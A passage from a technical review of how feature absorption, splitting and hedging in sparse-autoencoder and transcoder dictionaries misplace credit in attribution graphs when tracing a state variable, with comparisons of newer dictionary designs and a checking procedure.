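A and B have equal influence when d is only 1/3. At d = 0.9, A has about 5% of the influence and B about 95%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give A a share of 1 − d and B a share of d. With either score, any absorption gives B influence, and pruning may remove A before the analyst can add up the signed paths.

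The same weights can also lead an analyst to credit a component with an update that never happened. Suppose absorption is complete and Maria swaps the apple for a pear, which has no latent of its own. The main latent then switches on as if the box had just been filled. Before the swap, A adds 1 to the main latent's input and B subtracts 1. After the swap, A still adds 1 but B contributes nothing. An analyst who compares the two tokens will credit B with the apparent update, because only B's contribution changed.

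### Why the usual checks can miss it

An analyst could try to confirm the credit by removing each component in turn. With full absorption, the results are:

| Component removed | "Occupied" in the model's activation | "Occupied" in the reconstruction | Size of reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without A, the model has lost the state, but the apple latent still fires and adds "occupied" to the reconstruction. Without B, the apple latent stops firing and the main latent fires instead. If the analyst reads the result from the dictionary, neither component seems to matter. The analyst can see that A matters and B doesn't only by measuring the model's own activation.

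The analyst can't detect this problem from the error term, because the reconstruction was perfect in the original run. An error appears when A is missing, but the analyst will see it only by recalculating it. Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors at their original values when they perturb the simplified model behind an attribution graph. The error nodes in their graphs also have no incoming edges, so an analyst could not trace even a large error back to A.

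Integrated gradients don't solve the problem either. If we turn A up gradually from 0 to 1 while B stays on, the main latent stays inactive until A's strength passes d. The method therefore credits A with 1 − d, which falls to zero under full absorption. This accurately estimates how much removing A would change the reconstruction, but the reconstruction no longer depends on A the way the model does.

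These results assume that the apple latent's encoder reads only f2. Training doesn't require this, since the apple feature never appears without "occupied". The encoder row could also be f2 + r f1, with a bias of −r, for any r ≥ 0. The latent would still fire at 1 on an occupied box with an apple and stay silent on an occupied box without one. Every such encoder has the same loss on the training data, but the credit differs. A now gets r, B gets 1, and the bias gets −r. At r = 1, A's role is visible because it gets as much credit as B, and removing A turns the apple latent off, as it should. B still gets credit it doesn't deserve.

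Training loss alone doesn't determine how an absorbing latent divides the credit. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the absorbing latent's encoder responded only to the child feature, so credit for the parent feature would go to whatever wrote the child. It is unclear whether this case is the more common one in language models. The first-letter task is poorly suited to testing this, because the same token supplies both the word and its first letter. If credit for "starts with S" goes to whatever wrote "short", it may end up in the right place by accident. A state update is a harder case, since one component may represent the apple while another computes that the box is occupied.

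### How pruning hides a split variable

Splitting causes a different problem by dividing a variable's influence among several latents. Suppose occupancy has an influence of 0.30 on the model's answer, averaged over many stories. In a narrow dictionary, one "occupied" latent carries all of it. In a wider one, six latents share it, for boxes with fruit, tools, clothes and so on, and each has an average influence of 0.05. If the analyst discards every latent with an influence below 0.08, the narrow dictionary's latent stays but all six in the wider one are lost. Occupancy then disappears from the wider dictionary's circuit, even though it is just as important as before.

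This can happen even if the six latents never fire together, because averaging over stories lowers the credit each one gets. In a graph for a single story, the one that fires would keep its full 0.30. A single-story graph can still miss a variable that several latents represent at once, as with the many overlapping latents that Bhalla and colleagues found for years and temperatures.

Fixed cut-offs of this kind are common. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes every edge whose attribution is below a set size. Marks and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1 in a case study of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, matches a verb to a distant subject. They chose a high value so they could label all the latents by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and recovered only 21% of the model's performance, measured against a model with all its nodes ablated. The cut-off removes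 small contributions whatever their cause, so we can't tell how much of the missing 79% was due to splitting.

Attribution graphs normally use a cumulative rule instead. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest until they account for about 80% of the total, then prune the edges with a threshold of 98%. This rule removes less of a split variable but can still remove most of it. Suppose seven unrelated latents have an influence of 0.10 each, and occupancy accounts for the remaining 0.30. If one latent carries occupancy, it ranks first and is kept. If six latents share it equally, at 0.05 each, the seven unrelated latents rank above them and account for 0.70. Only two of the six are then kept before the total reaches 0.80, so the graph shows a third of occupancy's influence.

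Large graphs often go through an earlier cut to fit in memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the 7,500 most influential latents, on the grounds that the rest are unlikely to be important. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the top 4,096 and then prunes to 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. Limits this high are probably safe for a variable split among six latents, but less safe for one that a very wide dictionary has split among hundreds, because latents that are individually unimportant can be important together.

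An obvious fix is to add up the influence of related latents before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues group latents into what they call *supernodes*. For example, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so they treat the three as one. They tried grouping latents automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They say that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information.

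*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping, but the method works only on graphs that another tool has already computed. If that tool has pruned away most of the "occupied" latents, a better grouping can't recover them.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Splitting also makes it hard to generalize from one graph to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", then looked for a latent that fired on all twelve, but found only latents that fired on some of them. The latents seemed to get less general as the dictionary got larger. Graphs for the twelve prompts would therefore attribute the same word to different latents, even if the model produces it in much the same way each time.

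A more detailed example is how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number must be above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier traced this ability to MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the one in the prompt and lower those of years before it. The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents. Its researchers built an attribution graph for this single prompt and took the 16 most influential latents for each of the ten most likely answers. They then changed the year in the prompt and measured which answers each latent promoted.

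The latents behaved differently from the neurons. Two of the most influential ones promoted large numbers but showed no clear dependence on the year in the prompt. One would promote 62 even if the war had started in 1790. Another latent, by contrast, contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714.

The narrow latent looks like the kind of split described earlier, in which each latent covers a small part of a variable's range. Goodfire suspects there are many more like it. If so, a graph for 1711 would credit a latent that plays no part when the year is 1750. Similarly, for someone tracing a character count, the explanation of an update from 12 to 17 might include none of the latents involved in an update from 62 to 67.

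This suggests splitting but doesn't prove it. The researchers hand-picked the latents they describe for their clear or interesting behaviour, so these may not be typical. They also measured each latent's effect separately, but the comparison with the starting year may emerge only when many latents act together. In that case, the model could be making the comparison exactly as Hanna, Liu and Variengien described, even though no single latent shows it.

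### The missing latents for words that start with E

The most direct evidence of misplaced credit comes from a small, informal follow-up to Chanin and colleagues' first-letter study. It used 5,000 prompts in which the right answer was always E, and a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 5. For each latent, the follow-up multiplied the activation by the gradient of the original study's logit score.

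On average across all the prompts, two latents had about ten times the attribution of any other. A researcher who wanted a small circuit for "starts with E" would keep those two and ablate the rest. But in about 20% of the individual prompts, a different latent had the highest attribution, and the circuit would leave it out.

The follow-up found little sign of absorption in the failed prompts. If the top latent stood for a particular word and had taken over the letter's direction, as the "short" latent did for S, its decoder column should point slightly towards those of the two main latents. The follow-up counted a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either one as a sign of this. Only 6% of the top latents in the failed prompts met this threshold, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary.

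The threshold was probably not too strict. In the case Chanin and colleagues examined, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, and the main latent had one of about 0.6. If the two latents resembled each other only through this shared direction, their cosine similarity would be the product, about 0.07, which is low but still passes the threshold. If absorbing latents for E are similar to this one, ordinary absorption explains at most about 6% of the failures, or roughly 1% of all prompts.

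The other latents may have identified the word, and later layers may have worked out its first letter from that. A latent for "Env" could raise the score of E in this way without containing any of the "starts with E" direction. The follow-up suggests that there may also be backup latents, which raise the score of E when the main ones do not. It also considers a kind of absorption in which one latent takes over another's effect on the output instead of its activation, but points out that the training objective does not favour this, because the sparsity penalty applies to activations and not to their effects.

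The 20% is not an absorption rate, because the main latents may still have been firing in some of the failed prompts but had less effect than another latent. The attributions were also single-gradient estimates that the follow-up did not confirm by ablation, and they cover only one letter in one dictionary.

Still, the result makes the analyst's job harder. In the worked example, an analyst could recover from absorption by searching for latents that contain some of the "occupied" direction, but the same search would have missed most of the latents that mattered in this result.

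### What attribution graphs can and cannot confirm

Ameisen and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, describe splitting and absorption as ways that latents can end up at the wrong level of abstraction. In splitting, the latents are too specific. Absorption can leave a general latent with exceptions, such as one for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The researchers expect a solution to need dictionaries that represent general and specific concepts side by side. A smaller dictionary might have more general latents, but it would capture less of what the model does.

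Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that the important latent may be inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to know what kept the "can't answer" latents off, but the graph doesn't include those latents. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", focusing on latents that fired on at least one of the two.

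The same comparison could uncover an absorbed state if the analyst used two versions of Maria's story, one with an apple and one with an object that has no latent of its own. The main latent fires only in the second version, so the analyst would know to add it to the graph for the first. In the worked example, its incoming edges would then be 1 from A and −1 from B, showing that A had been writing "occupied" and that B had cancelled it in the main latent. This works only if the analyst already suspects which latent is missing or thinks of the right pair of stories.

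A graph can also describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the described and actual computations *mechanistic faithfulness*, and they stress that even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. To measure it, they perturbed both a small 18-layer model and the simplified version behind its graph. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew substantially over further layers.

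The graph did better at predicting the effect of ablating one latent on another. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72 over 20 prompts. The relative sizes of the effects in a graph are therefore informative, at least for latents that fire. This test can't reveal a link from A to a silent main latent, because the graph contains no such link.

Confirming each link in a chain also does not confirm the whole chain. Under full absorption, the graph in the worked example shows a path from B to the apple latent to the "occupied" signal. Both links pass a test, since removing B silences the apple latent, and subtracting the apple latent's contribution from the model's activation removes the "occupied" signal. But removing B leaves the state intact, because B never wrote it. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note of their own experiments that, with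 attention held fixed, the direct effects in a graph are almost bound to be confirmed, so the real test is whether the later effects follow. In the worked example, that means removing B and checking whether the model still treats the box as occupied.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misplace credit by replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built network that computes a logical formula in two layers. The first layer computes intermediate results, and the second combines them. The trained transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating another latent in the second layer. An analyst would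 conclude that the second layer does nothing, although the network cannot compute the answer without it.

The network had only 16 possible inputs and the transcoder had 32 latents per layer, enough to memorize the answers. A transcoder trained on a language model may be much less likely to learn the same shortcut. But the error would matter a great deal for a state update, because the update is often the second step. If an early layer represents "takes the apple out" and a later layer computes that the box is empty, a transcoder of this kind could attribute both steps to the early layer. Unlike absorption, this error doesn't require a parent and child feature, so a dictionary with no absorption could still put the update in the wrong layer.

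No published study appears to have tested directly whether absorption or splitting misdirects the credit for a state update. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption will make circuits of latents harder to describe, but their experiments measure which latents fail to fire, not where the credit goes instead. The E prompts come closest to such a test, but they contain no update to trace because the first letter of a word never changes. Ge and colleagues came closest to tracing an update when they followed the credit for a square-bracket latent in GPT-2 small back to one attention head. Nobody has reported whether another latent fires in its place when the bracket latent doesn't, or whether the same head would still get the credit.

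## Can better dictionaries or better checks recover the variable?

An analyst who doubts a latent's trace can train a different kind of dictionary or test the existing one more carefully. Several newer designs show much less absorption in the first-letter test, with a 90% reduction in one comparison. No published result appears to show a similar reduction for a state that changes, so an analyst who uses one of these designs still has to check the dictionary.

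### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. The smallest contains only the first few latents and the largest contains all of them. Jin and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents, whose four inner dictionaries held 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the total. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation with its own latents alone, and the loss adds up their errors:

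loss = Σ_m ||a − a_hat_m||²

Here a_hat_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A further term, left out here, revives latents that have stopped firing.)

The toy hierarchy from the proof of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose the "occupied" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the apple latent only to a larger one. When the box holds an apple, the activation is f1 + f2. If the apple latent has fully absorbed occupancy, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the "occupied" latent fires. The box holds an apple on 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the average error. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, absorption reduces the average penalty by only 0.05λ, which is far less for any realistic λ.

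This protection depends on where the latents fall in the order. If both are in the smallest dictionary, every dictionary in the nest contains both, and absorption lowers the loss just as before. A latent for a very common object could easily end up in the smallest dictionary.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight measures when L0 was between about 40 and 200, though their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. Above an L0 of 200, the advantage on those measures often disappeared.

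One of those measures bears directly on tracking a variable. It starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an unwanted property, such as a person's gender when it should be judging their profession. The test sets a few latents to zero, usually 20, and measures how much of the unwanted property disappears. The removal works well only if those latents carry nearly all of the property. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs did worse on this test, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. An analyst who wants a short list of latents for "occupied" therefore has a better chance with a Matryoshka SAE, although its advantage on this test didn't appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

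### The opposite error in narrow dictionaries

A very small dictionary has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named *feature hedging* in 2025. If correlated features can't all have their own latents, one latent represents a mixture of them.

We can see this by allowing the toy dictionary only one latent. Let its direction be c f1 + s f2, with length one, and ignore the sparsity penalty. The parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the best direction is the one that maximizes

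0.20 c² + 0.05 (c + s)².

The solution is c = 0.97 and s = 0.23, a tilt of about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. This mixture matches neither feature, but its average reconstruction error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that points exactly along the parent.

Hedging and absorption distort the main latent, "occupied", in opposite directions. Absorption gives its encoder a negative component along "apple", so the latent fails to activate on boxes that hold an apple, which lowers recall. Hedging gives the encoder a positive component along "apple", so an apple that isn't in any box can weakly activate the latent, which lowers precision.

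Hedging also gives some credit to the wrong component. Suppose, as before, that component A writes "occupied" and component B writes "apple". In a box with an apple, A adds 0.97 to the hedged latent's input and B adds 0.23, so B gets almost a fifth of the credit for "occupied", which only A wrote.

An analyst can't avoid both hedging and absorption just by changing the dictionary's width. A narrow dictionary has to mix features, while a wide one has room for the specific latents that cause absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains narrow dictionaries by design, so its most general latents are the ones to check for hedging. Its larger dictionaries should limit the tilt, because a tilted "occupied" latent leaves a reconstruction error whenever the box holds something other than an apple.

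### Penalties on similar latents

C²R keeps an ordinary dictionary and adds the penalty across many inputs that Jin and colleagues derived from their diagnosis of absorption. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder column and add

ρ² (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two columns, or zero if that is negative, and ‖z_i‖ is the square root of latent i's summed squared activations over a batch. The factor ρ² is there to leave unrelated latents alone. When the researchers removed it, or applied the penalty to every pair instead of the nearest one, reconstruction got much worse.

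Their absorption scores for dictionaries with an L0 of about 100 are as follows, where lower is better:

| Dictionary | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Orthogonal (OrtSAE) | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

According to the paper's text, C²R has the lowest absorption on all three models, but Matryoshka's is lower on Gemma and Llama in the paper's results. C²R is lowest only on Qwen3-8B, where even the ordinary dictionary scores below 1%.

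The argument for C²R is that it preserves the model's predictions better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, C²R scored 0.963 on Gemma, BatchTopK 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960. For someone tracking a variable, Matryoshka's 0.003 lower score seems a small drawback, since it leaves roughly half as much absorption as C²R.

It is also unclear how much of C²R's gain comes from consistency across inputs. OrtSAE penalizes similar decoder columns, and C²R also discourages them because training can shrink its penalty by lowering ρ. OrtSAE achieved most of C²R's reduction on Gemma, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (6.2–10.2% for OrtSAE and 4.7–8.4% for C²R, from five training runs each).

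C²R's penalty is also weak when an absorbing latent carries only a little of the general direction. In the earlier example of the word "short", the absorbing latent and the main latent for S probably had a cosine similarity of about 0.07. Even if they were nearest neighbours, ρ² would be only 0.005. An apple latent could likewise carry enough of the "occupied" direction to keep the main latent from firing, even though the two latents are nearly orthogonal.

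### Dictionaries with parents and children

A more direct approach is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In the design that *Tree SAE* proposes, each latent can have a parent, and a child can fire only if its parent fires:

child's activation = (its usual activation) if the parent is above zero, otherwise 0

A child latent can be active only when its assigned parent is active, which rules out full absorption between the two. The latents are arranged in levels, and training requires each level and all those before it to reconstruct the activation together. Training also periodically assigns new parents to children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens.

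On GPT-2 small, these dictionaries had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. Their main drawback was that many latents never fired.

However, the rule requires only that the parent's activation be above zero. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for times that fires on words such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent fires weakly on those words, which satisfies the rule even though politics is not a kind of time. An "occupied" latent could satisfy the rule in the same way by staying barely active whenever the apple latent fires, and an analyst who ignores weak activations would still conclude that the box is empty.

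To detect such false pairs, the paper also requires the decoder columns of both latents to point along the direction of a probe trained for the child's concept. The political latent fails this test because its supposed parent has little to do with politics.

A tree also allows each latent only one parent, which is awkward when representing the state of several boxes. "Box 3 holds the apple" implies both "box 3 is occupied" and "the apple is in a box". If the latent for the apple in box 3 has only one of these as its parent, it can still absorb the other.

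*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents an *adaptive-graph* dictionary, in which a latent can have any number of parents. In a test on 24 synthetic features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two, it identified the parents of all 24 correctly. A tree dictionary found none of the eight pairs of parents. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, 24% of the latents with parents had more than one.

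Their method also tries to undo absorption. It splits a child's decoder column into parts that point along its parents and a remainder:

d_child = Σ_p δ_p d_p + r

It then moves each parent's part back by adding δ_p times the child's activation to the parent's activation. The reconstruction stays the same. In the fully absorbed toy dictionary with unit-length columns, the apple latent fires at 1.41 and δ for "occupied" is about 0.71. The repair raises the "occupied" latent from 0 to 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1, the correct value.

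Finding the parent is difficult because the method requires, among other things, that a parent fire on enough of the inputs where the child fires. Under full absorption, the two never fire together, so this criterion would reject the pair that needs repair. This may explain why the repair only partly works. When Shen and colleagues applied it once to a finished dictionary, full absorption fell from 38.9% to 27.6%, and reconstruction barely changed.

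The adaptive-graph dictionary, trained from the start with this method, had an absorption score of 9.2%, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary dictionary, 12.7% for Matryoshka and 5.1% for a tree. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in sparser dictionaries, which casts doubt on Shen and colleagues' claim that the tree benefits from its lower L0 (41 instead of 50). The tree's score still calls for caution, because a dictionary can score well on 26 letters even if most of its hierarchy makes little sense. Only 19% of the tree's parent-child relations passed all three of Shen and colleagues' validity tests, compared with 70% for the adaptive graph.

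The adaptive graph also made single latents more useful for interventions. Ablating the best latent for a letter lowered that letter's score by 3.9 logits on average, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary dictionary. We would expect this larger drop if other latents carried less information about the letter.

### One direction for reading and writing

A much simpler idea is to *tie* the weights, using the same direction for a latent's encoder row and decoder column. In the absorbed toy solution, the main latent detects "occupied without an apple" but adds plain "occupied" (f1) to the reconstruction. A tied latent can't do this, because if it adds f1 it also reads f1, so it fires on every occupied box, with or without an apple. An apple latent that also contained some of f1 would then add "occupied" a second time. With a small sparsity penalty, the best tied solution in this toy case is one latent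 per feature.

But features in real models overlap. An untied encoder can compensate by subtracting the directions of features that interfere with the one it is reading. A tied encoder can't do this without also changing the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction.

The Othello work described earlier gives a hint about changing variables. The number of latents that detected a square's state rose from nine to 33 when the researchers untied the weights and tried earlier layers. They changed both at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from untying, but tying the weights clearly didn't give each square its own latent.

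### Dictionaries for states that last

All these designs reconstruct one token at a time. Temporal SAEs add the assumption that some properties stay the same from token to token. A simple version would penalize every change in a general latent's activation, with weight γ.

In the ten-token log "Box gets apple. The apple stays. Emptied.", the main latent changed four times although the state changed only twice. A latent that changed only when the state did would save 2γ. Absorption lowers the total activation over the log from about 9.5 to 8, which saves about 1.5λ. The steadier latent therefore gives the lower loss once γ exceeds about 0.75λ.

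The same penalty does not discourage a late start. If a latent for the event "puts the apple in" absorbs "occupied" at the token where the apple arrives, the general "occupied" latent switches on one token late. It still changes just as often, so its penalty stays the same. Temporal training could therefore produce a smooth trace that still shows the update at the wrong token. No published work appears to have tested such a dictionary on a state that changes at known points in a story.

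Recurrent language models offer a more direct view of updates. Their recurrent layers keep a memory in a matrix instead of looking back at earlier tokens, and each token writes a change to that matrix. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained dictionaries whose units each have the same form as one of these writes. Researchers can therefore replace the model's own write with the dictionary's version and measure how much the predictions change.

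In a small Qwen model, the inserted unit kept the predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In Mamba-2-370M, the figure was 88.1%. Young also derived a formula for how a small write affects the score of a later token:

change in score ≈ (product of the forget gates since the write) × (match with the later token's query) × (match with the predicted word)

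The forget gates determine how much of the memory survives each step. If every gate were 0.9, about 35% of a write's effect would remain after ten tokens. An analyst could use the formula to calculate how long a recorded state should last, which is much harder in a transformer.

These results don't yet show that the dictionary recovers a state variable. Young doesn't track a named variable or measure absorption, and the dictionary uses the usual TopK limit on active units, so absorption could still occur. Fewer than 1% of the units reappeared in dictionaries trained with other random seeds, and the replacement test did no better than chance in a larger Qwen model. The method also doesn't cover ordinary attention, so it can't be applied to the transformers that most of this research concerns.

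### A procedure for checking a variable

The absorption scores for Matryoshka, C²R, tree and adaptive-graph dictionaries all come from first letters. A low score is a good reason to try one of these dictionaries first, but whether it follows Maria's box is a separate question. An analyst can check in six steps:

1. Train a probe for "occupied" on the model's own activations. Confirm that changing the activation from "occupied" to "empty" changes the model's answer.
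2. List the tokens where the box is occupied and the probe detects this, but the main latent is silent. Sort them by object, event, type of text and time since the last change.
3. At those tokens, calculate how much every active latent contributes along the probe's direction.
4. Collect the latents that regularly fill the gaps and read them together as one family.
5. Repeat the search in dictionaries with another width and another random seed.
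6. Find the component that gets credit for the update, replace its output and check whether the state itself changes.

In step 1, the best direction for reading a variable may be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose the model's directions for "occupied" and "apple" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. For a probe to be unaffected by apples, it must be perpendicular to the apple direction, so it points along "occupied" minus half of "apple". Moving an activation towards "empty" along this probe subtracts "occupied" but also adds some "apple", which could easily affect the answer. A safer direction for the intervention is the difference between the average activations for occupied and empty boxes, taken from stories that mention the same objects.

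Step 3 needs a comparison with matched stories in which the box is empty. Subtracting each latent's average contribution in those stories removes the small accidental overlaps that SAEBench's absorption score would count.

Once the analyst has a family, three sums help to locate any remaining gap. The first is the signal along the probe's direction in the model's own activation, the second is the contribution of all the latents, and the third is the contribution of the family. With invented values, scaled so that an occupied box normally gives 1.0, the possibilities at a token where the main latent is silent are:

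| Model's activation | All latents | Family | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Other members of the family carry the state |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | The family is incomplete |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The dictionary failed to reconstruct the state |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The model doesn't hold the state here in this form |

A better dictionary could help in the third case but not in the fourth. The first case could be absorption or splitting. To confirm that the model uses the signal, the analyst can repeat the test from the "short" example, ablating the other latents with and without their component along the probe's direction.

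The analyst should choose the family on one set of stories and test it on another, because among 65,000 latents some will fill the gaps by chance. Even if the family follows the box without error in 60 independent test stories, the true failure rate could be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

For step 5, comparing the histories that two families give makes more sense than looking for identical latents. One dictionary may divide "occupied" by object and another by type of text, yet both sums can show the box filling and emptying at the same tokens. Training rewards absorption in the same way for two seeds of the same design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement between a wide ordinary dictionary and the narrow inner part of a Matryoshka SAE is more convincing, because the main danger is absorption in the first and hedging in the second.

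Step 6 requires two stories that are as similar as possible, one in which Maria takes the apple out of the box and one in which she takes a cup out of the sink. Suppose the family's attributions point to a particular MLP layer. The analyst runs the apple story and, at the words that describe the removal, replaces that layer's output with its output from the cup story. If the layer made the update, the model's later activations should still represent the box as "occupied", and the model should still answer "apple". Putting the layer's output from the apple story into the cup story should have the opposite effect. The contents of other boxes should stay the same in both tests.

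Recording the signal's strength as well as the model's answer can reveal a component's contribution when several components do the same job. Suppose an occupied box has a signal of 1.0, the model answers "empty" below 0.5, and two attention heads each subtract 0.8 when the apple leaves, which lowers the signal to −0.6. Removing one head raises the signal to 0.2, which shows that the head took part in the update. The answer is still "empty", so a check of the answer alone would miss that head's contribution. Replacing both heads' outputs brings the signal back to 1.0 and changes the answer.

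### Reading the model without a learned dictionary

Since the procedure starts with a probe, the dictionary may be unnecessary if the only aim is to know when the box is occupied. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, and Martin-Linares and Ling consider the discovery of unlabeled features to be the clearest advantage of SAEs. A probe can follow only a variable that someone has thought of and labeled. It may also read information that the model doesn't use, as with the "removed" tag at the box number.

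Another option is to trace a computation through the model's own MLP neurons. Researchers have usually avoided this because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they often used the output of the whole MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring each neuron before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

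They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for a given input and calculates all the attributions in one backward pass instead of ten.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The correct continuation of "The athlete that the managers like" is a singular verb that agrees with "athlete", despite the plural "managers" in between. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest and set all the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE latents with the same performance were no smaller.

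Using neurons directly avoids the absorption and splitting that occur in a sparse dictionary, because there is no dictionary to train. It also leaves no reconstruction error. But a variable can still be spread across many neurons. In a case study of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the output score. If 100 neurons each accounted for 0.3%, the circuit would leave out all of them, even though together they accounted for 30%.

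The researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 in the Dallas circuit and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The sixth group, "state", had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

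The agreement test is closer to state tracking than the first-letter test is, because the model has to hold the subject's number across several words. But the number never changes within a sentence, so the test involves no update. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads still run, but they are not part of the circuits, and RelP holds their attention patterns fixed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads affected the character count about four times as much as MLP layers did. A circuit of MLP neurons for that count could pass a similar test and still leave out most of the components that update it.
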